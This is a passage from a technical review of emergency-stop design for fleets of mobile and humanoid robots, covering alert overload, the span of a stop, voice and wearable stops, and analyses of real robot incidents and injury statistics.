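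These limits are rules of thumb for control rooms, where an operator may need several minutes to diagnose an alarm, so they don't transfer directly. Stepping out of a robot's way takes much less time. But watching for alarms is the operator's job, while a floor worker has to notice them during other work and may have only a second or two to react.

A low average workload does not prevent robots from needing help at the same time either. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of one robot that ten robots learning to handle objects would occupy a shared operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the object. The paper notes that these averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once. At the upper figure, each robot needs help about 3% of the time. If their problems were independent, about one request in four would arrive while another robot needed help.

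### Fewer alerts, sent to the right person

A system can prioritise the most urgent alert. For moving robots, the time until a collision is a reasonable measure of urgency, and the nearest robot is not always the most urgent. A robot 6 metres away approaching at 1.5 m/s will arrive in 4 seconds, while one 3 metres away approaching at 0.5 m/s will take 6 seconds.

*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that directs an operator's attention to the robots with the highest risk or uncertainty. The method assumes that all the robots are identical and does not account for network delays. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) advise using such calculations to guide operators, not dictate to them. This makes sense for a supervisor, who may know something the software does not, but a worker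 with 4 seconds to move has no time to weigh advice.

Hiding the less urgent alert is also risky, because the worker might step out of one robot's way and into the path of the other. It would be safer for the second robot to stop until the worker has dealt with the first. *Reverse to Advance* proposes a similar approach for requests for help, a queue in which only the robot that needs help pauses, but does not test it with several robots.

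Another remedy is to replace the separate horns with one shared channel, such as a single wristband that carries the alerts of every robot. The signals then cannot mask each other. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for people among robots, but a calculation shows one condition it would have to meet. Twelve robots with 15-second alerts would keep the channel busy 30% of the time. If alerts arrived at random and played in turn, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of

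$$\frac{0.30 \times 15}{2 \times (1 - 0.30)} \approx 3.2 \text{ seconds}$$

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 4.8 metres in those 3.2 seconds. With 2-second alerts, the average wait falls to about 0.04 seconds. A shared channel should therefore use short signals and let an urgent one interrupt the rest. The channel is also a single point of failure, because one flat battery would silence every robot's warnings.

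A system can also alert only the person best placed to respond. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested this with a nursing robot that collected medicines. The 20 participants worked in pairs, with one person near the robot in an augmented-reality headset and the other at a remote screen. Both solved Sudoku puzzles until the robot asked one of them for help with a staged failure, such as a box it couldn't grip. The system chose the person based on ability, past speed and workload.

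Compared with choosing at random, this raised the share of failures the pair resolved in time from 69% to 85% and cut the robot's total wait for a solution from 313 to 258 seconds. Participants solved as many puzzles as before.

The person near the robot succeeded in at least 99% of cases under either method, while the remote person improved from 40.5% to 55%. These averages imply that the better method sent roughly two-thirds of the failures to the person near the robot. The results support asking people on the spot, who can just pick up a box, but doing so interrupts them more often.

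A collision warning needs a faster response than a request for help. In the team's simulations, which drew on an earlier study, the local person took 10 to 50 seconds to solve a problem, far longer than anyone has to avoid a robot. The warning must also reach everyone in the robot's path, including anyone standing just behind the nearest person.

### Which robots should a stop reach?

ISO defines an emergency-stop device's span of control as a "predetermined section of the machinery". By default, each device should stop the whole machine. A designer can choose a different span if, for example, stopping every linked machine would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily.

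A stop button's predetermined span is easy to define on a production line, where the machines stay in place. But a mobile robot that starts the day next to a wall button may later be at the other end of the building. The designer can define the span as a list of robots or as an area, such as everything in one hall. With a list, the button might stop a distant robot but not a visiting one in front of the worker that isn't on the list. Using an area requires a way to track which robots are in it.

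The table compares three spans for a fleet of 20 robots. The last row assumes four robots per zone and one false stop per robot in each eight-hour shift, with each stop taking two minutes to clear.

| | One robot | Zone | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast if the person can reach the robot's own button | Slower if the system must first work out which robots are inside | Fast, because any button can send the same message to all |
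| Confusion | The person must choose the right robot | The person must know where the zone ends | No choice to make |
| Escape routes | Other robots keep moving and may cut off the way out | Robots may stop in the way out or queue at the edge | Robots stop wherever they are, including in doorways |
| Working time lost to false stops | 0.4% | 1.7% | 8.3% |

The whole-fleet stop is the easiest for a person in danger to use, and it best fits ISO's requirement that people should not have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. Its main weakness is the loss from false stops, which grows with the square of the fleet's size because a larger fleet has more robots to cause false stops and each stop halts more robots. Under the same assumptions, the loss is 16.7% with 40 robots. A manager facing such losses might remove buttons or discourage people from pressing them.

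A fleet stop can also create danger far from the original problem. In the tests that Long and colleagues ran on a real humanoid, 5 of 90 stops failed even during the three easiest movements. If ten such robots had to stop at once and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would fail is

$$1 - \left(\frac{85}{90}\right)^{10} \approx 44\%$$

An unrelated stop could hurt a person next to a robot on the far side of the building. This objection is much weaker for robots that stay stable without power.

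Stopping only some of the robots doesn't have to make the others crash into them. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) describes a control method that gives each robot a priority and prevents collisions between them, even if one robot brakes for any length of time or all brake together. This mathematical result does not cover people walking between the robots.

### Stopping a zone

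Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) note in *No Need to Stop the Fleet* that one fallen object or faulty vehicle can bring an entire fleet of automated guided vehicles to a standstill. They propose that the system instead close off a small area, called a *dead zone*, while the rest of the fleet keeps working.

Their model divides the floor into square cells. Vehicles already inside the dead zone must stay there, and those whose routes avoid it carry on. Any other vehicle either drives into the zone and stops or goes around it anticlockwise. For a zone three cells wide, a vehicle that would have crossed the middle in 4 steps takes 8 to go around. The team proved that vehicles taking this detour will not collide if vehicles keep a minimum distance apart, and found the same in simulations.

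The model contains no people, and some of its rules would be dangerous for someone who had asked for the zone. Under the simpler strategy, vehicles whose routes cross the zone keep driving until they enter it. The guarantee against collisions doesn't apply inside, so vehicles could drive up to an injured worker there. Vehicles taking the detour would circle in the cells next to the zone, across the path of anyone trying to leave or help. A zone meant to protect people would have to make vehicles stop outside it and keep a way out clear.

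The zone would also have to be fairly large. With a 0.3-second delay and one second of steady braking, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.2 metres before it stops. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 2.1 metres in that time. The edge of the zone must therefore be at least 3.3 metres from the person in every direction, so a square zone would measure at least 6.6 by 6.6 metres. Ogorelysheva and colleagues assume that a dead zone covers less than 1% of the floor. A square of this size would meet that condition only on a floor larger than about 4,400 square metres, so in a small workshop it may be simpler to stop everything.

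On a larger floor, a button could send an emergency stop to every robot that might reach the person and a protective stop to the rest of the fleet. The distant robots could resume once the system confirmed where the problem was, so a false stop would delay them by a few seconds instead of two minutes.

The system needs a reliable way to decide which robots are nearby. The fleet manager, the central software that assigns tasks and routes, usually does this. It is typically ordinary software running on an ordinary network, with no performance level. If it crashes or has an outdated position for one robot, the stop may not reach that robot. A "pause all" button on a fleet manager's tablet is therefore a normal stop, even if it looks like an emergency stop.

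A safety-rated controller can avoid this problem by sending the same stop message to every robot, which doesn't require tracking their locations. The Siemens humanoid cell already sends checked safety messages to one robot over ordinary Wi-Fi. An engineer can also calculate a failure rate for the transmission without certifying the robot-tracking software, which is another argument for fleet stops.

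### Radio buttons paired with the wrong robot

If a worker picks up the handset for robot 3 but stands in front of robot 7, pressing the stop button will stop robot 3 while robot 7 keeps moving. A watchdog cannot detect this mistake, because the handset's link to robot 3 is working.

Such mix-ups could easily be more common than equipment failures. Suppose a worker takes the wrong handset once in 1,000 eight-hour shifts, or once in 8,000 hours. The reference design for a wired stop has a calculated rate of one dangerous failure in 136 million hours. The mix-up would be about 17,000 times as frequent, so more reliable electronics would make almost no difference to the worker's safety.

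Designers could make the handset and its robot show the same bright number, or require the worker to touch the robot with the handset to pair them. Both measures depend on workers checking the number or pairing the handset every time. A handset that stops every robot in the area removes the need to choose one, but an accidental press interrupts more work.

### A shout that every robot can hear

A spoken "stop" has no fixed span of control, because its reach depends on the noise. Suppose a recogniser needs a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 5 dB and a worker's shout reaches 85 dB(A) at 1 metre. In open space, the distance at which it would work is

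$$r = 10^{(85 - N - 5)/20} \text{ metres}$$

where $N$ is the noise in dB(A). In a quiet hall at 60 dB(A), every robot within 10 metres would stop. At 75 dB(A), the distance shrinks to 1.8 metres, and at 85 dB(A) it is about 56 centimetres. The same word could halt half the fleet during a lunch break and not even the nearest robot an hour later. This is hard to reconcile with a "predetermined section of the machinery".

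The wrong robots may also respond to a shout, since an idle robot may recognise one that a noisier, moving robot misses. Someone who sees several robots stop might assume that every robot has.

The robots could share what they hear, so that one recognised "stop" halts them all. If each robot had a 14% chance of missing the command and their errors were independent, three robots would all miss it only about 0.3% of the time. But the same burst of noise could affect all three. A false stop would also halt every robot. MIT's forklift would have made about 40 false stops in an eight-hour shift. Five such machines in separate parts of a site could together make 200, or one every 2.4 minutes. If each took two minutes to clear, the fleet would be stopped for most of the shift. Putting a robot's name before the command would reduce false stops, but a frightened person may not know or remember the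 name.

Kiangala and Wang (2022), in *An Experimental Safety Response Mechanism for an Autonomous Moving Robot*, extended a voice stop to an entire plant for emergencies when nobody is near a stop button. An operator says "emergency" into a microphone, and a speech-recognition program sets a value in the plant's controller. The controller then switches off two outputs, one for the plant and one for its robots.

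Kiangala and Wang tested the program on a Siemens industrial controller, using stored values in place of the wired start and stop buttons. They assumed that the microphone could pick up the command from a long distance and suppress background noise, which is the hardest part of stopping a plant by voice. The experiment therefore shows how to connect recognised speech to a controller, but not whether the microphone would pick up an operator's command across a noisy plant.

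Unlike a wired button, the connection is also not fail-safe. If the speech program crashes, the controller receives no command and the plant keeps running. The wired stop buttons would still work, and Kiangala and Wang intend the voice command to supplement them.

Their system also teaches a mobile robot to drive to the nearest of four exits on an evacuation signal, so that it isn't stranded in a danger area. They assume that the robot's route never crosses people's paths. In a real evacuation, people may leave their usual paths and head for the same exits, so the robot could block their way out. Stopping the robot in place avoids this unless it is already in a doorway. A plant should therefore use separate words for "stop" and "evacuate", and test both with robots in the worst places.

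### Worn devices that keep robots away

A worn device can warn robots about a person instead of warning the person about each robot. Amazon has used such a vest in warehouses where robots carry shelves. The robots detect the vest and slow down or change their route, so the wearer doesn't have to notice an alert, choose a robot or give a command. One vest works for any number of robots, which avoids both overlapping alarms and the limits of fan-out.

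Robots have to react to the vest early enough, so the 3.3-metre distance calculated for a stop zone applies here too, plus an allowance for errors in the measured position. If the position is wrong by up to 1 metre, robots should start braking at least 4.3 metres from the wearer. Several robots that each keep this distance could still surround the wearer and block every aisle, so the fleet also needs a rule that leaves one route open.

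The greatest danger is a vest that has stopped working. If robots take a missing signal to mean that nobody is there, the whole fleet will miss anyone whose vest has a flat battery or who forgot to put one on. Someone who makes 20 visits a day to the robots' area and wears a working vest on 99% of them goes in unprotected about once a week. A gate that opens only for a working vest would prevent most of these unprotected visits, and a watchdog should stop nearby robots if the vest's signal disappears. The robots still need their own sensors to detect anyone who follows a colleague through the gate without a working vest.

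## Incidents and observation of people trying to stop a robot

Unlike laboratory volunteers, the people near a robot in a real incident may be busy with other jobs and may never have practised stopping it. A useful comparison of incidents covers what the robot did, what could have stopped it, who knew about that control and could reach it, how long the stop took, and whether noise played a part.

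### The dancing humanoid in Cupertino

A video that spread in March 2026 shows a humanoid robot dancing too close to a table at a restaurant in the Chinese hot-pot chain Haidilao. Its hands hit the table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. An employee grabbed the robot while using her phone, apparently to look for the controls in its app, according to Jacobs in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*. Two colleagues came to help. The robot kept marching in place while all three held it, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*.

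The restaurant was in Cupertino, although Hoodline (2026) places the incident in neighbouring San Jose on a Tuesday, matching the place and date of an X post reproduced in the article. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, names the branch and its street. Two local broadcasters, KTVU and ABC7, also give Cupertino in *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). Ngo adds that the incident took place a few weeks before the video spread.

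An employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", as quoted by The American Bazaar. The company said that staff had moved the robot closer to the table at a guest's request and that the limited space had affected its movement (SFist, 2026), which is compatible with the employee's explanation.

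The company's denial of a malfunction is plausible because the dance was preprogrammed. The description "out of control" is harder to dismiss, because three employees could not make the robot stop. If the robot was working correctly, fault-detection software would have found nothing wrong, so stopping it depended entirely on the staff.

It is unclear what controls the staff had. Most reports mention a phone app, but The Daily Beast describes staff fumbling with a remote control. The American Bazaar writes that the robot, apparently an AgiBot X2, may have had a kill switch that the staff didn't know how to use. NBC's technology analyst Joanna Stern made a similar point, according to HotNews' *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*. Neither report confirms that this robot had such a switch. If it had one on its body, the employee holding the robot may have been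 able to reach it the whole time.

Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot kept moving for about another minute after it hit the table, until staff deactivated it. An app is a poor emergency control because the user has to unlock a phone, open the app and find the right command. Here the employee was also holding on to the robot, and Ngo reports that all three had to duck its arms. Nobody was hurt. None of these reports mentions noise as a problem or says whether the robot could respond to a spoken command.

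### The operator who lost the remote control

A humanoid robot kicked a remote control out of its operator's hand on 7 September 2026 in Shaoxing, eastern China. The fullest account is *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), from the Mexican news channel adn Noticias. The robot moved quickly towards the operator a few seconds after he started its program. After the kick, he dodged another movement, picked up the control and moved back, and the robot finished with a martial-arts bow.

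Unlike the restaurant staff, the operator knew how to control the robot and was holding the controls. Neither adn Noticias nor Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* mentions another way to stop it. Khaama Press, citing Fox News, reports that the operator regained control and no one was injured. Neither account says how long this took or suggests that noise mattered.

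It is uncertain why the humanoid robot kicked the remote from an engineer's hand during a test in China. The Russian state outlet RT en Español reports in *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) that the developers blamed a fault in the control feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor, but Khaama Press says nobody had announced a cause. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences without giving a source.

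According to Libero's *Robot sferra un calcio a un ingegnere durante un collaudo in Cina*, the robot was running preset movements. The bow may have been the end of the routine, in which case the operator might not have stopped the robot. The video is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a person can recover a lost control.

The incident is better evidence of a weakness in handheld stops. A watchdog wouldn't necessarily have helped, because an undamaged remote control can keep transmitting from the floor. An enabling switch would have signaled the robot to stop as soon as the operator let go of the control, although a humanoid also has to stop without falling on him. A simpler precaution would have been to stand out of kicking range, since the control worked by radio.

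In a 2025 test, a Unitree H1 humanoid knocked over the computer controlling it, and only a complete power shutdown ended the incident, according to OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an AI-generated summary in an incident database. A2 CNN's *Robot in China goes "crazy", starts attacking operator with "kicks and punches"* (2025) apparently describes the same test. In that account, the robot was attached to a small crane, two employees rushed away from it, and one of them stopped it by pulling the crane. The accounts differ on how the robot was stopped, though both could be partly right. The computer was close enough for the robot to hit, so the people running the test could lose their normal means of control just when they needed it.

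### Humanoids that hit children

A five-year-old girl lost four teeth when a Unitree humanoid kicked her in the face during a martial-arts demonstration at a museum in Hubei, China. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that her family and the museum's operator settled. Manufacturers told Mint that they knew of nobody seriously hurt by a humanoid, which is hard to reconcile with her injuries unless they said so before this happened.

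*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes another case, in which engineers said the robot was working "as intended". As in Cupertino, a robot can follow its program correctly and still hit someone.

A better stop button might not have prevented either injury. A kick can land before anyone has time to react, so keeping the audience further away would probably have protected these children better.

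In Shaanxi province on 21 March 2026, a dancing humanoid spun towards a crowd and hit a boy in the face. A stop after the first blow could still have prevented more. According to Attack of the Fanboy, handlers tried to drag the robot away and had trouble finding an off switch. CafeMom, apparently describing the same video, reports that they moved it back and it danced to the end of its routine. Both are entertainment sites working from a short clip, and it isn't clear that the handlers tried to switch the robot off.

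### Factory deaths where colleagues struggled to help

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot arm. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* recounts that he climbed over a safety fence and accidentally activated the arm, which crushed him. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, and they were unfamiliar with the controls, so they had to watch until someone managed to switch the robot off.

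Hackaday doesn't say how long that took or mention noise. The colleagues apparently had a way to stop the robot close by, but it didn't look like a stop control. A fence gate that cuts the power when someone opens it protects the person entering, but it is much less useful for rescuing someone unless everyone nearby knows what it does.

Three years later, a hydraulic robot in the United States pinned a 34-year-old die-cast operator against a steel safety pole. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, based on a site visit and interviews, describes how the robot stalled against the man's body but kept pressing on his chest.

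The man had taken an air gun into the robot's area, probably to clean up scrap metal. A worker at the next station could not see him but heard an air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes before going to investigate. The worker could hear the hose over the noise but could not tell from the sound that anyone was in danger.

Colleagues then struggled with the robot's teach pendant and gave up on it. They fetched a pendant from another robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free the man. He died five days later. The report doesn't say why the original pendant didn't help, or whether anyone pressed an emergency stop. Stopping the robot might not have been enough, because it had already stalled and the rescuers needed to move it away from him.

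NIOSH's *Machinist is Pinned Between Parts of Metal Materials Handling Equipment* describes an incident with a machine that was not a robot. A supervisor heard the pinned machinist call for help and tried to retract the beam from the control panel. When that failed, he pressed the emergency stop and cut a hydraulic line to make the beam retract, but the machinist died.

Noise probably delayed a rescue at a Massachusetts scrapyard in 1994. NIOSH's *Massachusetts Laborer Dies When Caught in Conveyor Machinery at Scrap Metal Business* describes a man whose arm got caught in a conveyor on a platform about 25 feet (7.6 metres) above the ground. A co-worker heard his cries, but NIOSH thinks the noise had probably made them harder to hear.

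The co-worker didn't know how to stop the conveyor and couldn't understand the victim's instructions because he didn't speak Spanish. No emergency stop was within reach of the victim's work area, and one in another area was missing its red button. The co-worker went to find a colleague, who ran about 100 yards (91 metres) to the operator's booth. At 5 metres per second, the run alone would take 18 seconds.

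This case is the closest to shouting at a robot in a loud place, but it has limits as evidence. A conveyor has no microphone, and the report gives no noise level. The employer also refused to cooperate, so the investigators relied on sources such as fire department records, newspaper articles and information from OSHA. Their conclusion about noise is reasonable, but they could not test it.

### A watcher for every robot

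In the dance study *Somatic Safety*, professional dancers improvised with two connected robot arms during a series of three-day workshops. One dancer moved an arm by hand, and the other arm copied the movement as a partner for the second dancer. From the start, each arm had its own emergency-stop button and a team member assigned to watch the arm and press the button if needed.

The near miss in which an arm moved towards a dancer resting on cushions began with a mistake. The team had recorded a movement on one arm and replayed it on the other, which had different surroundings. A video of the incident shows how the people in the room reacted:

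| Time in the video | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | The button operator follows the end of the arm as it drops, and the software controller looks up |
| 20 seconds | The dancer draws in both arms and glances at the button operator; the software controller makes a concerned noise and stands up |
| 27 seconds | The arm changes direction and moves quickly towards the dancer's legs |
| 29 seconds | The arm comes close to the dancer's thigh, and the operator presses the button |

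People were visibly worried for about ten seconds before the stop, but nobody spoke. A voice stop could have been faster only if someone had said the stop word. The operator's hand was already over the button, and volunteers in Fukaya's experiment needed only 0.39 seconds on average to respond with a hand on the key. The operator may therefore have spent much of the two seconds after the arm changed direction deciding whether to press.

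The operator later said she had been unsure whether she had pressed the button properly. She had also worried about interrupting a dancer who was enjoying the exercise. Practising with the button could help with the first problem, but standards are meant to keep people from having to judge whether to interrupt someone.

Deciding whether to stop a robot can be difficult. In an earlier improvisation, a robot arm lightly struck a dancer's back while an operator watched with a hand over the stop button. The operator felt uncomfortable but did not press it, believing that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. The dancer later said that turning their back on the robot was intentional, so the operator was right. Someone watching a factory worker could wrongly make the same assumption.

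The emergency stop also halted only one arm. The other kept moving while its dancer and button operator briefly looked across at the first, but this caused no harm here. The team thought the cushions it had added for safety might have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

The arms also stopped automatically when a dancer moved them beyond their preset limits. This happened often and ended the improvisation, so the dancers wiggled the arms to find those limits. Workers who dislike frequent false stops might test a robot's limits in a similar way.

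The study is useful because it records hesitation that an accident report would probably leave out. But the researchers selected three examples from 60 video clips, the dancers were experts at avoiding collisions, and each published clip lasts less than three minutes. The clips show that a dedicated watcher can stop a robot in time, but they don't show that someone could stay that alert for an eight-hour shift.

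### What injury records show

No injury database described here records how often a stop was absent, out of reach or unused. The cases with the most detail can be compared only one by one:

| Case | Means of stopping | What delayed people | Role of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haidilao humanoid | App or remote control, perhaps a kill switch | Finding the control while holding the robot | Not reported |
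| Shaoxing humanoid | Remote control | The robot kicked it away | Not reported |
| Urada | Opening the fence | Colleagues did not know what it did | Not reported |
| Die-casting robot | Teach pendant | Late discovery, then trouble with the pendant | A neighbour heard the hose but did not know what it meant |
| Metal-handling machine | Emergency stop | The supervisor first tried to retract the beam | The supervisor heard the call for help |
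| Scrapyard conveyor | Control in the operator's booth | No button nearby, and the rescuer did not know how to stop it | Probably delayed help |
| Dance study | A button with its own operator | Deciding whether to press | Not reported |

A stop was clearly out of reach only at the scrapyard. People there and in Urada's case were delayed because they didn't know how to use the controls, and the same may have happened at the restaurant. Noise is a likely factor only at the scrapyard. These seven cases were chosen for their detail, so they cannot show how common these problems are.

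Larger collections of injuries cover more cases in less detail. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 robot accidents that injured workers in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. The robot caught or crushed part of the person's body in 191 of them (52%), and another 134 (36%) were collisions. About 46% of the accidents happened during operation and 43% during maintenance, so rules that protect only people doing routine work would miss many of them.

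Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the accidents, or 64%, to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous place. This category can hide problems with the stop. In one typical accident, someone removed debris without stopping the robot properly. That person may have been careless, but the button may also have been too far away, or restarting may have taken too long. NIOSH similarly suggested that the die-cast operator's behaviour may have been the major factor in his death, although the barrier around his robot had gaps of 32 and 19 inches (81 and 48 cm).

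The Korean study also describes three jobs in which people worked with robots while wearing earplugs. In two of them, the worker came within 2 metres of the robot with no barrier. Someone working in these conditions could miss an audible warning, but the study doesn't link earplugs to any accident, and none of the NIOSH investigations above lists hearing protection as a cause. The evidence that hearing protectors make robot warnings less safe therefore comes from experiments and acoustic calculations, not from known injuries.

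In the United States, OSHA data show that severe finger injuries, including amputations, are common with stationary robots, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. OSHA's severe injury reports contain employers' accounts of amputations, lost eyes and hospital stays, and cover only 32 of 54 states and territories, as *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* explains. If a colleague presses the emergency stop in time and the worker is only bruised, the reports won't include the incident.

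Investigations of deaths are also selective. A slow rescue is more likely to end in death, so these investigations probably include more failed stops than a fair sample of accidents would. Viral videos favour the unusual and the funny. They also miss many failures, because malfunctions during development usually stay out of public view, according to heise's *Humanoid robot lashes out during tests*.

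Suppose people try to stop humanoids 10,000 times and fail ten times. If half the failures but only one in 1,000 successes appear online, viewers will see about five failures and ten successes. They might conclude that stops fail a third of the time, when the true rate is 0.1%.

Hackaday reports at least 61 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2015, or about 2.5 a year. Neither that count nor the Korean one gives a rate per hour of operation. Calculating how often stops fail would require a record of every attempt to stop a robot, including those after which work resumed as normal.
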